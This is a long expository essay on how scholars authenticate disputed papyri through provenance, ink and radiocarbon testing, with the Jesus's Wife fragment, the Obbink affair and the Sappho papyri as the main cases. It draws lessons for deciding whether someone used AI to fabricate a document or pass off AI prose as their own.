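# Authenticating disputed papyri, and what the forgery record suggests for attributing AI-generated documents

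## What has to be decided about a disputed document

Authenticating a document means deciding whether it is what its owner or seller says it is. To authenticate ancient manuscripts, scholars mainly trace their ownership, analyse their ink and material, date their handwriting, and search their text for signs of copying. Teachers, editors, auditors and courts now face a related decision when they suspect that a language model, a program that generates text, produced a document. Forged papyri are a useful place to start because scholars have argued over them for more than 150 years and left a record of their mistakes.

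### Papyrus and its market

Papyrus is an ancient form of paper that Egyptian workers made by cutting the pith of a tall marsh plant into strips, laying one layer across another and pressing the two into a sheet. People around the Mediterranean used it for letters, receipts, contracts and books. Damp destroys papyrus, so nearly all surviving papyri come from the dry ground of Egypt (*Lovers of Sappho thrilled by new poetry find*, The Conversation).

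Most papyri on sale have no record of where they were dug up. Two associations of papyrologists describe the history of the trade in the Association Internationale de Papyrologues' *Joint statement (AIP-ASP) on the papyrus trade* (2022). In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, diggers found thousands of papyri, sometimes in legal but poorly documented excavations and often in secret. Dealers shipped them to Europe and North America, usually legally. Egypt tightened its rules as it regained independence, and the open market became a black market. UNESCO adopted a convention against trafficking in cultural property in 1970, and Egypt banned the domestic trade in 1983. The two associations now regard a papyrus acquired after 1970 as illicit unless its legal export is documented with certainty.

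Sellers benefit from claiming that a papyrus was outside Egypt before 1970. The manuscript scholar Brent Nongbri noted in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review that a London auction house was offering groups of papyri in February 2022 with the history "North London gentleman, in storage since the 1970s". Duke built much of its collection through a dealer named Fackelmann. Duke University Libraries' *Manuscript Migration* describes several of his claims about provenance (the documented history of an object, from its origin through everyone who held it) as demonstrably false.

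The classicist Theodore Nash argues in *Looting and Faking* that looted papyri, forged papyri and genuine papyri with careless owners all reach the market with the same scant documentation. A missing or false provenance is therefore a reason to investigate further, but does not by itself prove forgery.

Forgers favor small scraps of scripture or literature largely for the money. According to UnHerd (2024), papyri with ordinary contents sell for little, but the price of a scrap soars once a scholar publishes something extraordinary found in it. The clearest case is the supposed new fragments of the Dead Sea Scrolls, the Jewish manuscripts from caves near Qumran. Rasmussen (2017) counted more than 75 that had surfaced since 2002. Most were very small, and wealthy collectors and American evangelical institutions had bought the majority at enormous prices. The Lying Pen of Scribes' *A Database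 of Post-2002 Dead Sea Scrolls-like Fragments* later listed over 100, and scholars now commonly believe them to be modern forgeries.

The subject matter of the disputed fragments matched buyers' interests. Davis, in *Kipp Davis on the treasures of Qumran*, reported that one seminary paid an especially high price for a scrap containing a biblical passage against homosexuality. Klawans (2025), in *The Case for Retraction of Academic Authentications of Forged Fragments*, expects about one in five fragments from a random batch of Qumran texts to be biblical. But of the six new fragments in a 2005 article he examined, four contained text from Genesis or Isaiah and a fifth closely paraphrased Genesis.

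Small size helps a forger in other ways. A forger who writes only a few broken lines has fewer chances to make mistakes in grammar or handwriting, and readers can blame the torn edges for whatever makes no sense. Old material is also easy to find. *The Gospel of Jesus' Wife* (Bernhard, 2015) cites a warning that blank pieces of papyrus are on sale and would pass a radiocarbon test.

Some forgers have worked differently. In *Notes on a Forger's Methods*, Nongbri (2023) describes one who covered blank ancient sheets with meaningless signs and bound them into books, and who also glued tiny genuine scraps into a larger sheet. Wasserman and Choat report in *The Cable Guy* that Constantine Simonides, who used genuine papyri from a Liverpool collection around 1860, forged geographical works and letters as well as biblical texts.

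### The Jesus's Wife fragment, 2010 to 2016

The Jesus's Wife fragment is a good test of authentication methods because papyrologists, chemists, linguists and a journalist all examined it. The papyrus is smaller than a bank card and has 33 words in Coptic, the form of Egyptian that Christians in Egypt used, including "Jesus said to them, my wife".

- July 2010. A collector who wished to stay anonymous e-mailed photographs of the fragment to Karen King, a historian of early Christianity at Harvard. She thought it was probably a forgery and let the matter slide, as she told the journalist Ariel Sabar (Sabar (2012), in *The Inside Story of a Controversial New Text About Jesus*).
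- December 2011. The collector delivered the papyrus to Harvard by hand. The following March King took it to the papyrologist Roger Bagnall in New York, who judged it likely to be authentic.
- September 2012. King announced the fragment at a congress in Rome. The news release, Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Scholar Announces Existence of a New Early Christian Gospel from Egypt* (2012), presented it as the first evidence that some early Christians believed Jesus had married. Scholars began to dispute it within days.
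- April 2014. The *Harvard Theological Review* published King's article together with laboratory reports. None of the testing had produced evidence of a modern fabrication, according to Harvard Gazette's *Papyrus fragment put to test* (2014). In the same issue Leo Depuydt argued from the text that the fragment was a forgery. Later that month Christian Askeland reported that a second papyrus from the same owner, a piece of John's Gospel in Coptic, was a fake. This is the John fragment.
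- June 2015. The journal *New Testament Studies* published a set of articles against the fragment, including Bernhard's textual case. Its editorial, which bethinking's *The Gospel of Jesus' Wife* quotes, described the view that the fragment was a recent forgery as "now widely accepted".
- June 2016. Sabar (2016), in *The Unbelievable Tale of Jesus's Wife*, an investigation for *The Atlantic*, identified the owner as Walter Fritz, a German living in Florida. King said that the findings tipped the balance towards forgery, but that she would need scientific proof or a confession to be certain, in the words that PaleoJudaica (2016) reproduced.

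### Origin, maker and truth

According to the semiotician Umberto Eco, whose theory Fedeli summarises in *How to prove my Written Artefact is not a forgery?*, a forgery involves a false claim of identity, in which someone presents one thing as if it were another. Anyone judging a disputed document therefore has to ask whether it is what the person presenting it says it is. This question is separate from who or what made the document and whether its contents are true.

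An investigator can settle a document's origin without knowing who made it. By 2016 King and her critics agreed that the Jesus's Wife fragment was probably modern. *The Gospel of Jesus's Wife* (Almond 2022) names Fritz as the forger, but he has not admitted making the fragment, according to *SEO Atlantic GJW*, an online account of the affair. The case that the papyrus is a forgery does not depend on Fritz having made it. Naming him as the forger requires separate evidence, because a person can own a forgery without having made it.

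A document's origin also doesn't settle whether its contents are true. In 2012, when King thought the fragment was authentic, she said it did not prove that Jesus was married. She thought it was a copy of a text from the second half of the second century, more than a hundred years after his death, and so was evidence of what some Christians believed at that time. A forged document can be accurate. If a man loses the receipt for a real payment and makes himself a new one on the shop's letterhead, he has forged a receipt, but the sum on it is correct.

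### Two ways in which AI enters a dispute

People who ask whether AI wrote a document may want to know whether someone passed off a language model's prose as their own, as in a student's essay, a job application or a scholar's review of a colleague's paper. They may instead want to know whether someone used AI to fabricate a record, such as a letter from a landlord, an invoice from a supplier or a medical certificate.

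Only the fabricated record closely resembles a forged papyrus. The forger of the Jesus's Wife fragment invented an event, a scribe copying a gospel in ancient Egypt, just as someone who fabricates an invoice invents a sale. A real event would probably have left traces elsewhere that an investigator could look for. For a sale, the supplier would have a ledger entry and a payment in its bank account, and a clerk might remember the order. Unlike a papyrus, though, an invoice that exists only as a computer file has no ink to analyse or handwriting to date.

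The student's essay, by contrast, has a genuine date and sender, because the student did hand it in on that day and under that name. The dispute is only about how the text was produced. The evidence for that is the wording, any surviving drafts, and what the student can say about the work.

AI-written text is a forgery only if someone misstates its origin in order to deceive. Bernhard uses "forgery" for "a fake prepared with the intention to deceive", and Fedeli likewise separates forgeries from copies, replicas and imitations. If a bank has a language model draft a letter to a customer, then checks and sends it, the letter is genuine. If a fraudster sends the same words under the bank's name, the letter is a forgery, whether a model wrote it or he did. Eco treated good-faith misattribution as a separate case. An employee who forwards an AI-generated report believing that a colleague wrote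 it is mistaken about its origin but has not forged anything.

Fedeli reports a further distinction, from the conservation scientist Paul Craddock, between a new work that imitates something else and an object that someone has altered to make it appear more valuable. This distinction fits digital records well. A wholly invented invoice and a real one with a changed total are both fraudulent, but the altered invoice will match the supplier's books in every detail except the total.

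### How often a test goes wrong

Any method of authentication can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of genuine or human-written items that it wrongly flags as fake or AI-written, and its false negative rate is the share of fake or AI-written items that it passes as genuine or human-written. To measure either rate, an investigator needs to first try the method on a control set, which consists of items of known origin and of the same kind as the disputed one.

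Suppose an auditor tests a method for spotting fabricated invoices on 100 invoices that she knows to be genuine and 50 that she knows to be fabricated. It flags 4 of the genuine ones, a false positive rate of 4 per cent, and misses 10 of the fabricated ones, a false negative rate of 20 per cent. A fabricated invoice is therefore 20 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one (80 per cent against 4 per cent). Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. If all her test invoices came from large firms with printed forms, the 4 per cent rate may not apply to a plumber's handwritten bill.

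Manuscript scholars have made both kinds of error. Fedeli describes a reused parchment manuscript, now in Cambridge, that Agnes Smith Lewis acquired in 1895 and published in 1914 with the scholar Alphonse Mingana. Doubters wrongly tied it to Mingana and argued that Birmingham, the industrial city where he lived, had the technical means to produce fakes. This false positive lasted for decades. Research that Fedeli published in 2011 established that the manuscript had belonged to Saint Catherine's Monastery in Sinai. The opposite error occurred in 2016, when an academic press published the supposed Dead Sea Scroll fragments of the Museum of the Bible in Washington as genuine. In 2019, outside investigators concluded that all sixteen were modern forgeries.

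Such cases prove that errors happen, but not how often. The *Forging Antiquity Database of Forged Papyri* (Choat, Yuen-Collingridge and Bott, 2026) lists largely published or publicly known fakes that somebody has detected. Any such list omits forgeries that still pass as genuine, and the false negative rate depends on them.

A control set can also be lopsided if it includes genuine documents but no known forgeries. In the 2014 tests on the Jesus's Wife fragment, chemists at Columbia found that the ink matched that of other papyri from the first to eighth centuries. Comparison with ancient papyri can show that a genuine piece would pass, but a laboratory also has to test known forgeries to learn how often a forged piece would pass.

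### Existing comparisons with AI

A few writers have compared forged manuscripts with AI content, but none of them tests whether a method that works on one also works on the other. Murray makes the comparison in *When the Record Lies*, a university profile of Jonathan Klawans, a professor of religion at Boston University. Klawans's own paper does not mention AI. In it, he asks publishers to retract books and articles that presented forged scroll fragments as authentic, and in November 2025 Bloomsbury retracted one of the books he had named.

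Heather Murray, who wrote the profile, compares the persistence of those uncorrected publications to the way AI systems trained on flawed data confidently repeat falsehoods, and she adds that AI can spread errors much faster. Her comparison concerns what happens to false information once it is in circulation and does not address how anyone would recognise it.

*Real Enough?*, an essay by Maia Evill-Pearce in the history magazine EPOCH, deals more directly with detection. It compares AI-generated pictures of the past with forged artefacts such as the crystal skulls, which nineteenth-century Europeans probably carved and collectors took for ancient Mesoamerican work. Evill-Pearce mentions fabricated archival material, but her examples are mostly images. In one, she had an AI generate a "vintage photograph" of a newly opened Egyptian tomb and then identified its faults: a sphinx with three front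 legs, coins from the wrong period, and candles already lit when the tomb was opened. Papyrologists look for anachronisms in much the same way. But Evill-Pearce knew the image was generated before she examined it, and she had no genuine photographs for comparison, so this single test cannot show how often a reader using this method would be right.

Fedeli treats AI as a possible tool for forgers, who could have a model generate the irregular spellings and letter shapes of an early manuscript and then copy them onto old parchment by hand. She sees this as part of a cycle in which forgers learn what to avoid from every published argument against an earlier forgery.

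## Tracing a papyrus to its find-spot and its owners

An investigator who traces a papyrus starts with the present owner and works backwards, asking at each step who had it before and what shows that. The chain should end at a find-spot, the place where somebody dug the object up, ideally one that excavators recorded. Several kinds of record can support it:

- An excavation record gives the find-spot, the date of discovery, what lay nearby, and usually an inventory number or a photograph.
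- Export papers show when the papyrus left Egypt, who sent it, and whether it left legally.
- Contracts, invoices and auction catalogues record each change of owner.
- Letters and notes from scholars or dealers can place the papyrus with a certain person at a certain time.

A seller can forge any of these documents, so the investigator looks for confirmation from someone with no interest in the sale. Auction houses keep their own catalogues, notaries keep copies of signatures, and a museum archive may hold a dead professor's letters. The record also has to describe the papyrus closely enough to distinguish it from others, which a contract for "six Coptic papyri" does not do.

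### What an excavation adds

A papyrus from a controlled excavation, with unbroken custody afterwards, is almost certainly genuine. To get a fake into that chain, a forger would have to bury it where archaeologists were about to dig, or slip it into their store and alter their lists. Excavators also write their records before anyone has read the papyrus, when nobody yet has a reason to lie about it. (A version history, the saved sequence of drafts of a digital text, has the same advantage if the software saves it while the writer works.)

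The best-known excavated papyri come from Oxyrhynchus in Egypt, where the Egypt Exploration Society, a London charity, dug around 1900. Its editors publish them in numbered volumes, so a buyer can compare a papyrus on offer with the edition. Mazza (2026), in *Legal and Ethical Aspects of Oxyrhynchus Papyri Sales*, discusses two that were listed by a Vienna bookseller, numbers 475 and 1774 in the series. A buyer knows where those two came from, but still has to ask how they left the collection.

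The find-spots of many other manuscripts are disputed. In *The Hidden Lives of Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, Leggett (2026) points out that the standard catalogue of Greek New Testament manuscripts can give only a brief entry for one whose find-spot has long been debated. She recommends 4CARE, a database run from Oslo that gathers the evidence for Christian texts and objects from fourth-century Egypt. It has entries for 58 papyri with Greek text of the New Testament.

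A finder's or dealer's word about where a papyrus was found is a poor substitute for a record. In 1952 and 1953 the Palestine Archaeological Museum in Jerusalem bought a group of ancient scrolls. The Bedouin who found them, the Bethlehem dealer Khalil Iskander Shahin, or both said they came from Wadi Seiyal, a valley in the Judean Desert. According to Press (2024), in *The Provenance of the "Seiyal Collection"*, scholars had the wrong place for the scrolls, because looters had taken much of the material, if not all of it, from caves in a different valley, Nahal Hever.

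### The papers that came with the Jesus's Wife fragment

Karen King received more paperwork than most editors of papyri bought on the antiquities market. The classicist David Meadows quotes her description of it in rogueclassicism's *Returning to the Gospel of Jesus' Wife* (2016). The owner gave her a photocopy of a contract, dated 12 November 1999, for his purchase of "6 Coptic papyrus fragments, one believed to be a Gospel" from a German businessman, Hans-Ulrich Laukamp. According to a handwritten comment on the contract, Laukamp had bought them in Potsdam, East Germany, in 1963.

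The owner also sent scans of two photocopies. One was a typed letter to Laukamp, dated 15 July 1982, from Peter Munro, an Egyptologist at the Free University of Berlin. Munro wrote that a colleague, Professor Fecht, had identified one of Laukamp's papyri as part of the Gospel of John. The other was a handwritten note in German. According to a New York Times report quoted in Looting Matters (2012), the note's writer said that a Berlin professor, who had died by 2012, believed no other known text has Jesus speak of being married.

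These papers had obvious weaknesses. None gave a find-spot. The Munro letter did not mention the Jesus's Wife fragment, as King noted, and the contract did not describe the six papyri. The men who could have answered questions were all dead. Laukamp died in 2002, Gerhard Fecht in 2006 and Munro in 2009. Meadows adds that King should have been wary of photocopies, because photocopying hides correction fluid and other signs of tampering.

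In Live Science's *'Gospel of Jesus's Wife'*, the journalist Owen Jarus compared the story with outside records. Laukamp was living in West Berlin in 1963, when West Berliners could not visit Potsdam and could enter East Berlin only at Christmas, if they had family there. René Ernest, who represented Laukamp's estate, told Jarus that Laukamp did not collect antiquities. Axel Herzsprung, Laukamp's friend and business associate, said that Laukamp had never owned a papyrus. Either man could have been unaware of a few small scraps, but neither was selling anything and their accounts agreed.

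Jarus also found five notarised documents with seven of Laukamp's signatures from 1997 to 2001. Harvard could have given them to a handwriting examiner to compare with the contract. King and Harvard did not answer when Live Science asked whether anyone was doing so. Munro's letters were also available. A commenter on a blog post by Nongbri (2020) wrote that he had e-mailed King in October 2015 to tell her that Munro's papers were in a museum archive in Hannover, and that she never replied.

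### How investigators reached Walter Fritz

Laukamp's name led investigators to the owner, Walter Fritz. Laukamp's company, which machined metal parts, had a factory in Berlin and an office in Florida. Fritz was one of the signatories when its American branch registered in Venice, Florida, in December 1999.

Several people were investigating Walter Fritz before Ariel Sabar published. In Evangelical Textual Criticism's *More on the Gospel of Jesus' Wife and Walter Fritz* (2016), Christian Askeland, who had exposed the John fragment, credits Jarus with suspecting Fritz within weeks of King's announcement. Bernhard's *Postscript* (2017) records that Jarus reached Fritz by telephone in April 2014 and that Fritz denied owning the papyrus.

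Askeland saw a papyrus on the website of Fritz's photography business, Nefer Art. It bore a Greek love spell in small letters with accents, as in a modern printed edition. Fritz's wife was selling pendants containing scraps of papyrus, and in 2009 she had told her customers that the scraps came from a second-century Christian manuscript. Lisa Wangsness of the Boston Globe then found an article about a difficult date on an Egyptian tablet, which Walter Fritz had published in a German Egyptology journal in 1991. In it, Fritz thanked a professor with whom he had studied at the Free University of Berlin, where Munro had taught.

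Sabar reported that Fritz had been a master's student in Egyptology at the Free University from 1988 until 1992 or 1993, knew some Coptic and could draw. In October 1991 he became head of the museum in the former headquarters of the Stasi, the East German secret police. In March 1992 the museum's board ordered him to improve, partly because valuables had gone missing from storage, and he soon left. He had money troubles shortly before he first wrote to King in 2010. On 26 August 2012, about three weeks before her announcement, he registered the web address gospelofjesuswife.com.

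His answers changed as evidence accumulated. In November 2015 he told Sabar that he was not an Egyptologist, did not own the papyrus and did not know who did. In March 2016 he said he knew the owner, and about two weeks later he admitted he was the owner. He had also denied studying at the Free University or writing for a German journal until Sabar verified both. Asked who had translated the fragment for King, he first said "someone in Germany" and then said he had done it himself.

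Fritz denies that he forged the papyrus. He told Sabar that "the previous owner gave no indications that the fragment was tampered with". Bible History Daily's *Down the Rabbit Hole*, a summary of the investigation, found no conclusive proof that he made it. His training and debts show that he might have had the ability and motive to forge a Coptic text, but they count as evidence against him only once someone has established that the papyrus is a forgery. A former Egyptology student is also the kind of person who might honestly own Coptic papyri. It is harder to think of an honest reason for hiding that training from the scholar he had asked to study them.

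The contract has a further problem, unrelated to Fritz's character. Bernhard argues from its wording that the fragment's text depends on a document that went online in November 2002. If he is right, Laukamp cannot have sold the inscribed fragment in 1999.

### King's change of mind

King had known Fritz's name and had met him in December 2011. When she read Sabar's article, she realised that she knew almost nothing about him, according to a passage from The Atlantic that a reader quoted on America magazine's website. He had presented himself to her as a wealthy family man and had never mentioned the Egyptology institute or his formal study of Coptic.

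She now thought the fragment was more likely than not a modern forgery, according to MPR News' *'Jesus's wife' papyrus is likely a fake, professor now says* (2016). Christian Today's *'Gospel of Jesus' wife' was probably forged, academic who discovered it concedes* quotes her telling the Boston Globe that all the provenance material Fritz had given her appeared to be "fabrications". When Sabar asked why she had not looked into the owner's background, she replied, "Your article has helped me see that provenance can be investigated".

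That answer drew a lot of scorn. Meadows defended her, saying that papyrologists had worked that way for at least a century. Editors usually learn only that a piece came from an auction, or that a famous man, now dead, bought it in a Cairo shop. Meadows described the custom fairly, but King's papers contained far more information, some of it easy to check. Any history of the Berlin Wall would have given reason to doubt a West Berliner's purchase in Potsdam in 1963.

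It is debatable how much the investigation added. Most specialists had already rejected the fragment by 2015 because of its text and handwriting. But King remained unconvinced by those arguments for nearly four years, until Sabar's article persuaded her within a day or so. Schroeder and Spittler both wrote about the affair for a volume on Christian forgeries edited by Tony Burke. Schroeder makes a stronger claim, that provenance, and openness about the other papyri in Fritz's collection, were the main means by which scholars settled the question. Tests on the fragment alone had been inconclusive or unsatisfying.

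Even after she changed her mind, King maintained that the papyrus could in theory be authentic although its ownership story was false. She was right that this is possible, since some authentic papyri do have false ownership stories.

### Genuine papyri with false histories

Dirk Obbink, an American papyrologist at Oxford, was a general editor of the Oxyrhynchus papyri until 2016. Between 2010 and 2013 he made seven sales to Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops. Its owners, the Green family, were building the collection that became the core of the Museum of the Bible in Washington.

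The sales came to light in June 2019, when Michael Holmes of the Museum of the Bible released a copy of a contract, dated 17 January 2013, in which Obbink sold Hobby Lobby six items. Four were New Testament fragments that probably belonged to the Egypt Exploration Society, according to the society's *Professor Obbink and missing EES papyri* (2019). The society then used photographs to help identify 13 of its biblical texts, on papyrus and parchment, among Hobby Lobby's purchases. The museum agreed to return them, according to History News Network's *Hobby Lobby Will Return Biblical Antiquities Allegedly Stolen by Oxford Professor*.

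In June 2021 Hobby Lobby sued Obbink for more than $7 million. Christianity Today's *Hobby Lobby Sues Oxford Professor for $7 Million* (2021) reported that he had allegedly stolen 120 fragments from the society, and Hobby Lobby traced 32 of them to its own purchases. The company alleged that he had falsely claimed to own the papyri and lied about their provenance (The Art Newspaper, 2021). British police had arrested him in 2020 on suspicion of theft and fraud, then released him while they investigated. He denied the allegations and spoke of a "malicious attempt to harm my reputation and career" (Christian Today, *Oxford professor sued by Museum of the Bible over papyrus fragments*).

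Obbink never answered the suit. On 11 March 2024 a federal judge in Oklahoma entered a default judgment against him, according to *Judgment entered in favor of Plaintiff (Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc). against Defendant*, a post by ARCA, an association that studies art crime. He owes $7,085,100, with interest at 6 per cent a year from February 2013, plus legal costs, according to Nongbri's *The Hobby Lobby v. Dirk Obbink Ruling* (2024). News outlets do not seem to have reported any later ruling as of early December 2026. Because the judgment came by default, no court has tested the evidence at trial.

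The fragments were genuine. The society's excavators had brought them from Oxyrhynchus, and years later the society used its records to recognise them in another collection. Anyone who had caught the false ownership claims in 2013 and concluded that the papyri were fakes would have been wrong.

### The Sappho papyrus and other invented histories

Obbink's most famous publication was a papyrus with previously unknown lines by the Greek poet Sappho. He wrote in a book chapter that it had come out of cartonnage, the layers of waste papyrus and plaster from which Egyptian craftsmen made mummy masks and cases. According to the chapter, the cartonnage came from an old American collection, and the auction house Christie's had sold it in London in 2011.

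The papyrologist Michael Sampson later studied a private sale catalogue, said to be Christie's own, and showed that its photographs of the papyrus coming out of cartonnage were staged. In 2021 the publisher Brill retracted Obbink's chapter because it gave false information about the papyrus's provenance, as Nongbri reported at the time.

The Green family also had fragments of Sappho. In 2012 Scott Carroll, who bought manuscripts for them, showed an audience in Atlanta 26 small pieces and said they came from a mummy mask he had dismantled a few weeks earlier. Brian Hyland, a curator at the Museum of the Bible, later discovered that Carroll had planted some of the pieces in the mask.

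Carroll now tells the story differently. Nongbri (2026), in *Scott Carroll and the Sappho Papyrus*, transcribes a talk Carroll gave to Bible collectors in October 2026. Standing in front of a picture of the same fragments, Carroll said that scholars sometimes claim a text came from a mummy mask to hide its real source. He thought a former colleague at Oxford had more probably found his Sappho in a Turkish dealer's sales catalogue. Later in the talk, Carroll showed a fragment he had acquired the day before and refused to say where he got it.

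Most papyrologists still accept the Sappho papyrus as ancient because of its handwriting and text, but its history no longer supports that conclusion.

Someone inventing a provenance has good reasons to choose an old collection. It can place the papyrus outside Egypt before 1970 or 1983, when the rules on antiquities changed. Old auction lots often have vague descriptions, such as "a box of cartonnage", that could cover almost any scrap. The collector is also usually dead and can't contradict the story. Laukamp left no children or living relatives, which the archaeologist Paul Barford thought "convenient" for a forger.

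The people and firms named in disputed provenance accounts tend to be real. Laukamp, Munro and Fecht all existed, and Christie's does sell papyri. Confirming that a named collector lived in the right city at the right time therefore proves very little. It is more useful to look for a record of the particular papyrus that dates from the time and was outside the seller's control. Such records matter more now that anyone can use a language model to forge a convincing letter from a dealer who has died.

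### How much false papers prove

How much false papers should count against a papyrus depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely they are with a forgery than with a genuine piece. Suppose that 90 of every 100 forged papyri on the market come with false papers, and so do 60 of every 100 genuine ones, because the owners of recently looted papyri also need to hide where the pieces came from. The ratio is then only 1.5, and finding false papers should barely change anyone's mind about whether a papyrus is forged. If only 5 in 100 genuine papyri had false papers, the ratio would be 18, and finding them would be serious evidence of forgery.

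These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones, but looting is common enough that the first case is probably nearer the truth for papyri. The kind of falsehood also matters. A smuggler with a genuine papyrus needs a false owner and a false date. Fritz's papers also included a dead professor's opinion that the text was unique, which a forger needs more than a smuggler does, because he must persuade the buyer that the text is real.

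### The Jerusalem and Ishmael papyri

Two Hebrew papyrus fragments are still in dispute. The Israel Antiquities Authority has vouched for both, though neither was found in an excavation. Press (2025), in *Fake Dead Sea Scrolls*, reviews the problems with how each came to light and who owned it, and the evidence suggesting that both are forgeries. He places them after the Dead Sea Scroll-like fragments that appeared from 2002, and argues that fakes of a given type rise and fall with the market for authentic examples.

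The Jerusalem papyrus, which the authority announced in 2016 and dated to the seventh century BC, has two lines of writing that mention the city. Christopher Rollston, a specialist in ancient inscriptions, said that somebody had shown it to him in 2013, and The Daily Beast's *Does This Papyrus Prove Jerusalem's Ancient Jewish Kingdom Was Real?* inferred that the owner had been looking for a scholar to publicise it. Rollston planned to include the papyrus in a book on forgeries. The head of the authority's archaeology division replied that anyone who calls it a fake must "bring some kind of proof".

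The Ishmael papyrus is a fragment of a letter, with four torn lines that begin "To Ishmael send". The Israel Antiquities Authority recovered it from a man in Montana and presented it in 2022, dating it to the seventh or sixth century BC. His mother had received it on a visit to Jerusalem in 1965 from Joseph Sa'ad, curator of the Rockefeller Museum, and the dealer Halil Iskander Kandu, according to Israel Hayom (2022). Kandu, usually spelled Kando, is the same Khalil Iskander Shahin connected with the Seiyal scrolls, which the Rockefeller bought. The story fits what historians know of the Jerusalem antiquities trade, but it would also be an obvious one to invent. The authority thinks that looters probably took the papyrus from a cave in the Judean Desert.

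Joe Uziel, who directs the authority's Judean Desert scrolls unit, was "very certain" that the Ishmael papyrus is not a modern forgery, because its radiocarbon date matches the style of its handwriting. But radiocarbon dating gives the age of only the papyrus, and a forger can buy an old sheet to write on. Bible History Daily's *Israel Claims Rare Paleo-Hebrew Papyrus Recovered* noted that some scholars were more cautious because the piece may have come from the antiquities market.

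The authority's demand for proof makes sense for an excavated object, where a forgery would be surprising, but less sense for a scrap from the market, where forgeries are common and often only the owner can produce the missing records. For the Ishmael papyrus, a letter or photograph from 1965 showing those four lines would probably settle more than another laboratory test.

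## Testing the papyrus and the ink

Laboratories can test a papyrus even if it has no find-spot and no reliable record of its owners. Chemists can estimate the age of the sheet and work out what the ink is made of. They cannot yet routinely measure when somebody wrote on the sheet, which is usually the point in dispute.

### What each test measures

Radiocarbon dating estimates how long ago the papyrus plant died. Carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, forms constantly in the atmosphere, and living plants absorb it. A dead plant absorbs no more, and the carbon-14 in it decays, halving about every 5,700 years. A laboratory cuts a small piece from the papyrus, cleans off later contamination, burns it and measures how much carbon-14 is left. The level in the atmosphere has varied over time, so the laboratory uses tree rings of known date to convert its measurement into calendar years. Goslar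 and Helman-Ważny explain that a measurement with an uncertainty of 30 years either way may correspond to a span of 50 to 300 calendar years.

The other tests leave the papyrus intact, but none of them gives an absolute age, as Aspiotis, Bonnerot and Bosch point out in *How to date my Written Artefact?*

- Infrared spectroscopy measures which wavelengths of infrared light a material absorbs. It identifies the main substance at the spot under examination.
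- Raman spectroscopy measures how laser light changes when it scatters off a tiny spot. It can identify carbon and many mineral pigments.
- X-ray fluorescence makes the atoms in a sample give off X-rays of their own, which differ from element to element. It detects metals such as iron, copper and titanium.

What these tests can show depends on the type of ink. Carbon ink is soot or charcoal in a binder such as gum arabic, and it sits on the surface of the sheet. Iron-gall ink, the usual ink of medieval Europe, comes from a reaction between an iron salt and an acid from oak galls, and it soaks into the sheet. In *Material Studies of Historic Inks*, Ira Rabin (2021) describes a routine for telling them apart. The examiner first photographs the writing under near-infrared light, in which iron-gall ink fades and carbon ink stays black. The examiner then measures the metals with X-ray fluorescence,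 and finally uses infrared and Raman spectroscopy on difficult mixtures.

Iron-gall inks are well suited to comparison because the iron salts used to make them contained varying amounts of copper and zinc. Rabin compared the ink on three fragments in Cambridge and found the same ratios of copper and zinc to iron in all of them, which supported the view that they came from a single manuscript. The ink of the vowel signs had different ratios, so somebody had added them separately. Carbon ink, the common ink of antiquity, often contains no metal to compare, and a forger can make it from soot and gum.

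Microscopes can show whether a sheet was written on before or after it was damaged. An ancient scribe wrote on a sound surface, and the damage came later, so the ink should stop where the surface has flaked off or the edge has torn. Ink that has run into the damage suggests that somebody wrote on a sheet that was already old and broken.

### The 2014 laboratory reports

Laboratories in Arizona, Massachusetts and New York tested the Jesus's Wife fragment before the *Harvard Theological Review* published it in April 2014. They tested the John fragment alongside it. According to Rabin and Hahn (2020), in *Detection of Fakes*, the John fragment then passed as a genuine ancient papyrus and served as a reference.

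The radiocarbon laboratory in Arizona dated the papyrus to several hundred years before Christ. If correct, that date would have pointed to forgery, since a Christian scribe is unlikely to have written on a sheet that was already centuries old. But the researchers doubted the result because the sample was too small for them to finish cleaning it, as Harvard Magazine reported in *Papyrus and lampblack from the Gospel of Jesus's Wife appear ancient*. Rabin and Hahn attribute the failed dating to contamination.

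Noreen Tuross of Harvard then ran a second test with the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, which dated the papyrus to between 659 and 859. That was centuries later than the fourth-century manuscript to which King had first assigned the fragment. The John fragment turned out to be about the same age, which was a more serious problem because its text is in a dialect of Coptic that had died out by then.

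Rabin and Hahn consider radiocarbon dating the only one of these tests that contributed usefully to the debate. They add that the result shows how hard it is for a forger to buy papyrus of the right age.

Chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used infrared spectroscopy on fourteen spots, some with ink and some without. Each spot was a tenth of a millimetre square, so together they covered about a seventh of a square millimetre on a fragment of roughly 3,200 square millimetres. Every spot gave the spectrum of papyrus, with no sign of contamination. The Harvard Gazette listed this uniform composition among the results in the fragment's favour. Rabin and Hahn disagree because ancient papyrus is rarely uniform. Salts and other minerals collect in it unevenly, and infrared spectroscopy detects only the main material. They would have scanned the surface with X-ray fluorescence instead.

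At Columbia University, James Yardley and Alexis Hagadorn analysed the ink of both fragments with Raman spectroscopy. They compared the spectra with those of commercial lamp black (a soot) and vine black (a charcoal). They concluded that soot was the only pigment in either ink, that the two inks differed from each other, and that both closely resembled ink on dated ancient papyri.

Examiners also looked at the fragment through a microscope and under light of several wavelengths. According to the Harvard Gazette, they found no ink pooled on the lower fibres, where it would have collected if somebody had written on a damaged sheet. They also looked for signs that a forger had changed one letter in line four to turn "the woman" into "my wife", and found none.

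### How the results reached the public

Harvard announced that a wide range of scientific testing indicated that the fragment was "an ancient document". The testing supported only the claim that the sheet was ancient and the ink was of a kind that ancient scribes used. Leo Depuydt pointed out in the same issue of the journal that a forger could write with lampblack on ancient papyrus, and the laboratory tests could not rule this out. King nevertheless weighed the tests with the handwriting, language and historical context and concluded that the fragment was almost certainly the work of early Christians.

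Newspapers and magazines mostly followed Harvard's account. In Goodstein's New York Times story, *Papyrus referring to Jesus' wife is more likely ancient than fake* (2014), the MIT chemist Timothy Swager said that doctoring the fragment would have been "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Vergano (2014) kept closer to the laboratory findings, at least in his headline, *No Forgery Evidence Seen in "Gospel of Jesus's Wife" Papyrus*. Smithsonian Magazine's *The "Gospel of Jesus' Wife" Is Most Likely Not a Modern Fake* (2014) stated, "Chemical analyses show the text was written thousands of years ago". No analysis had dated the writing, and the papyrus itself was less than 1,400 years old.

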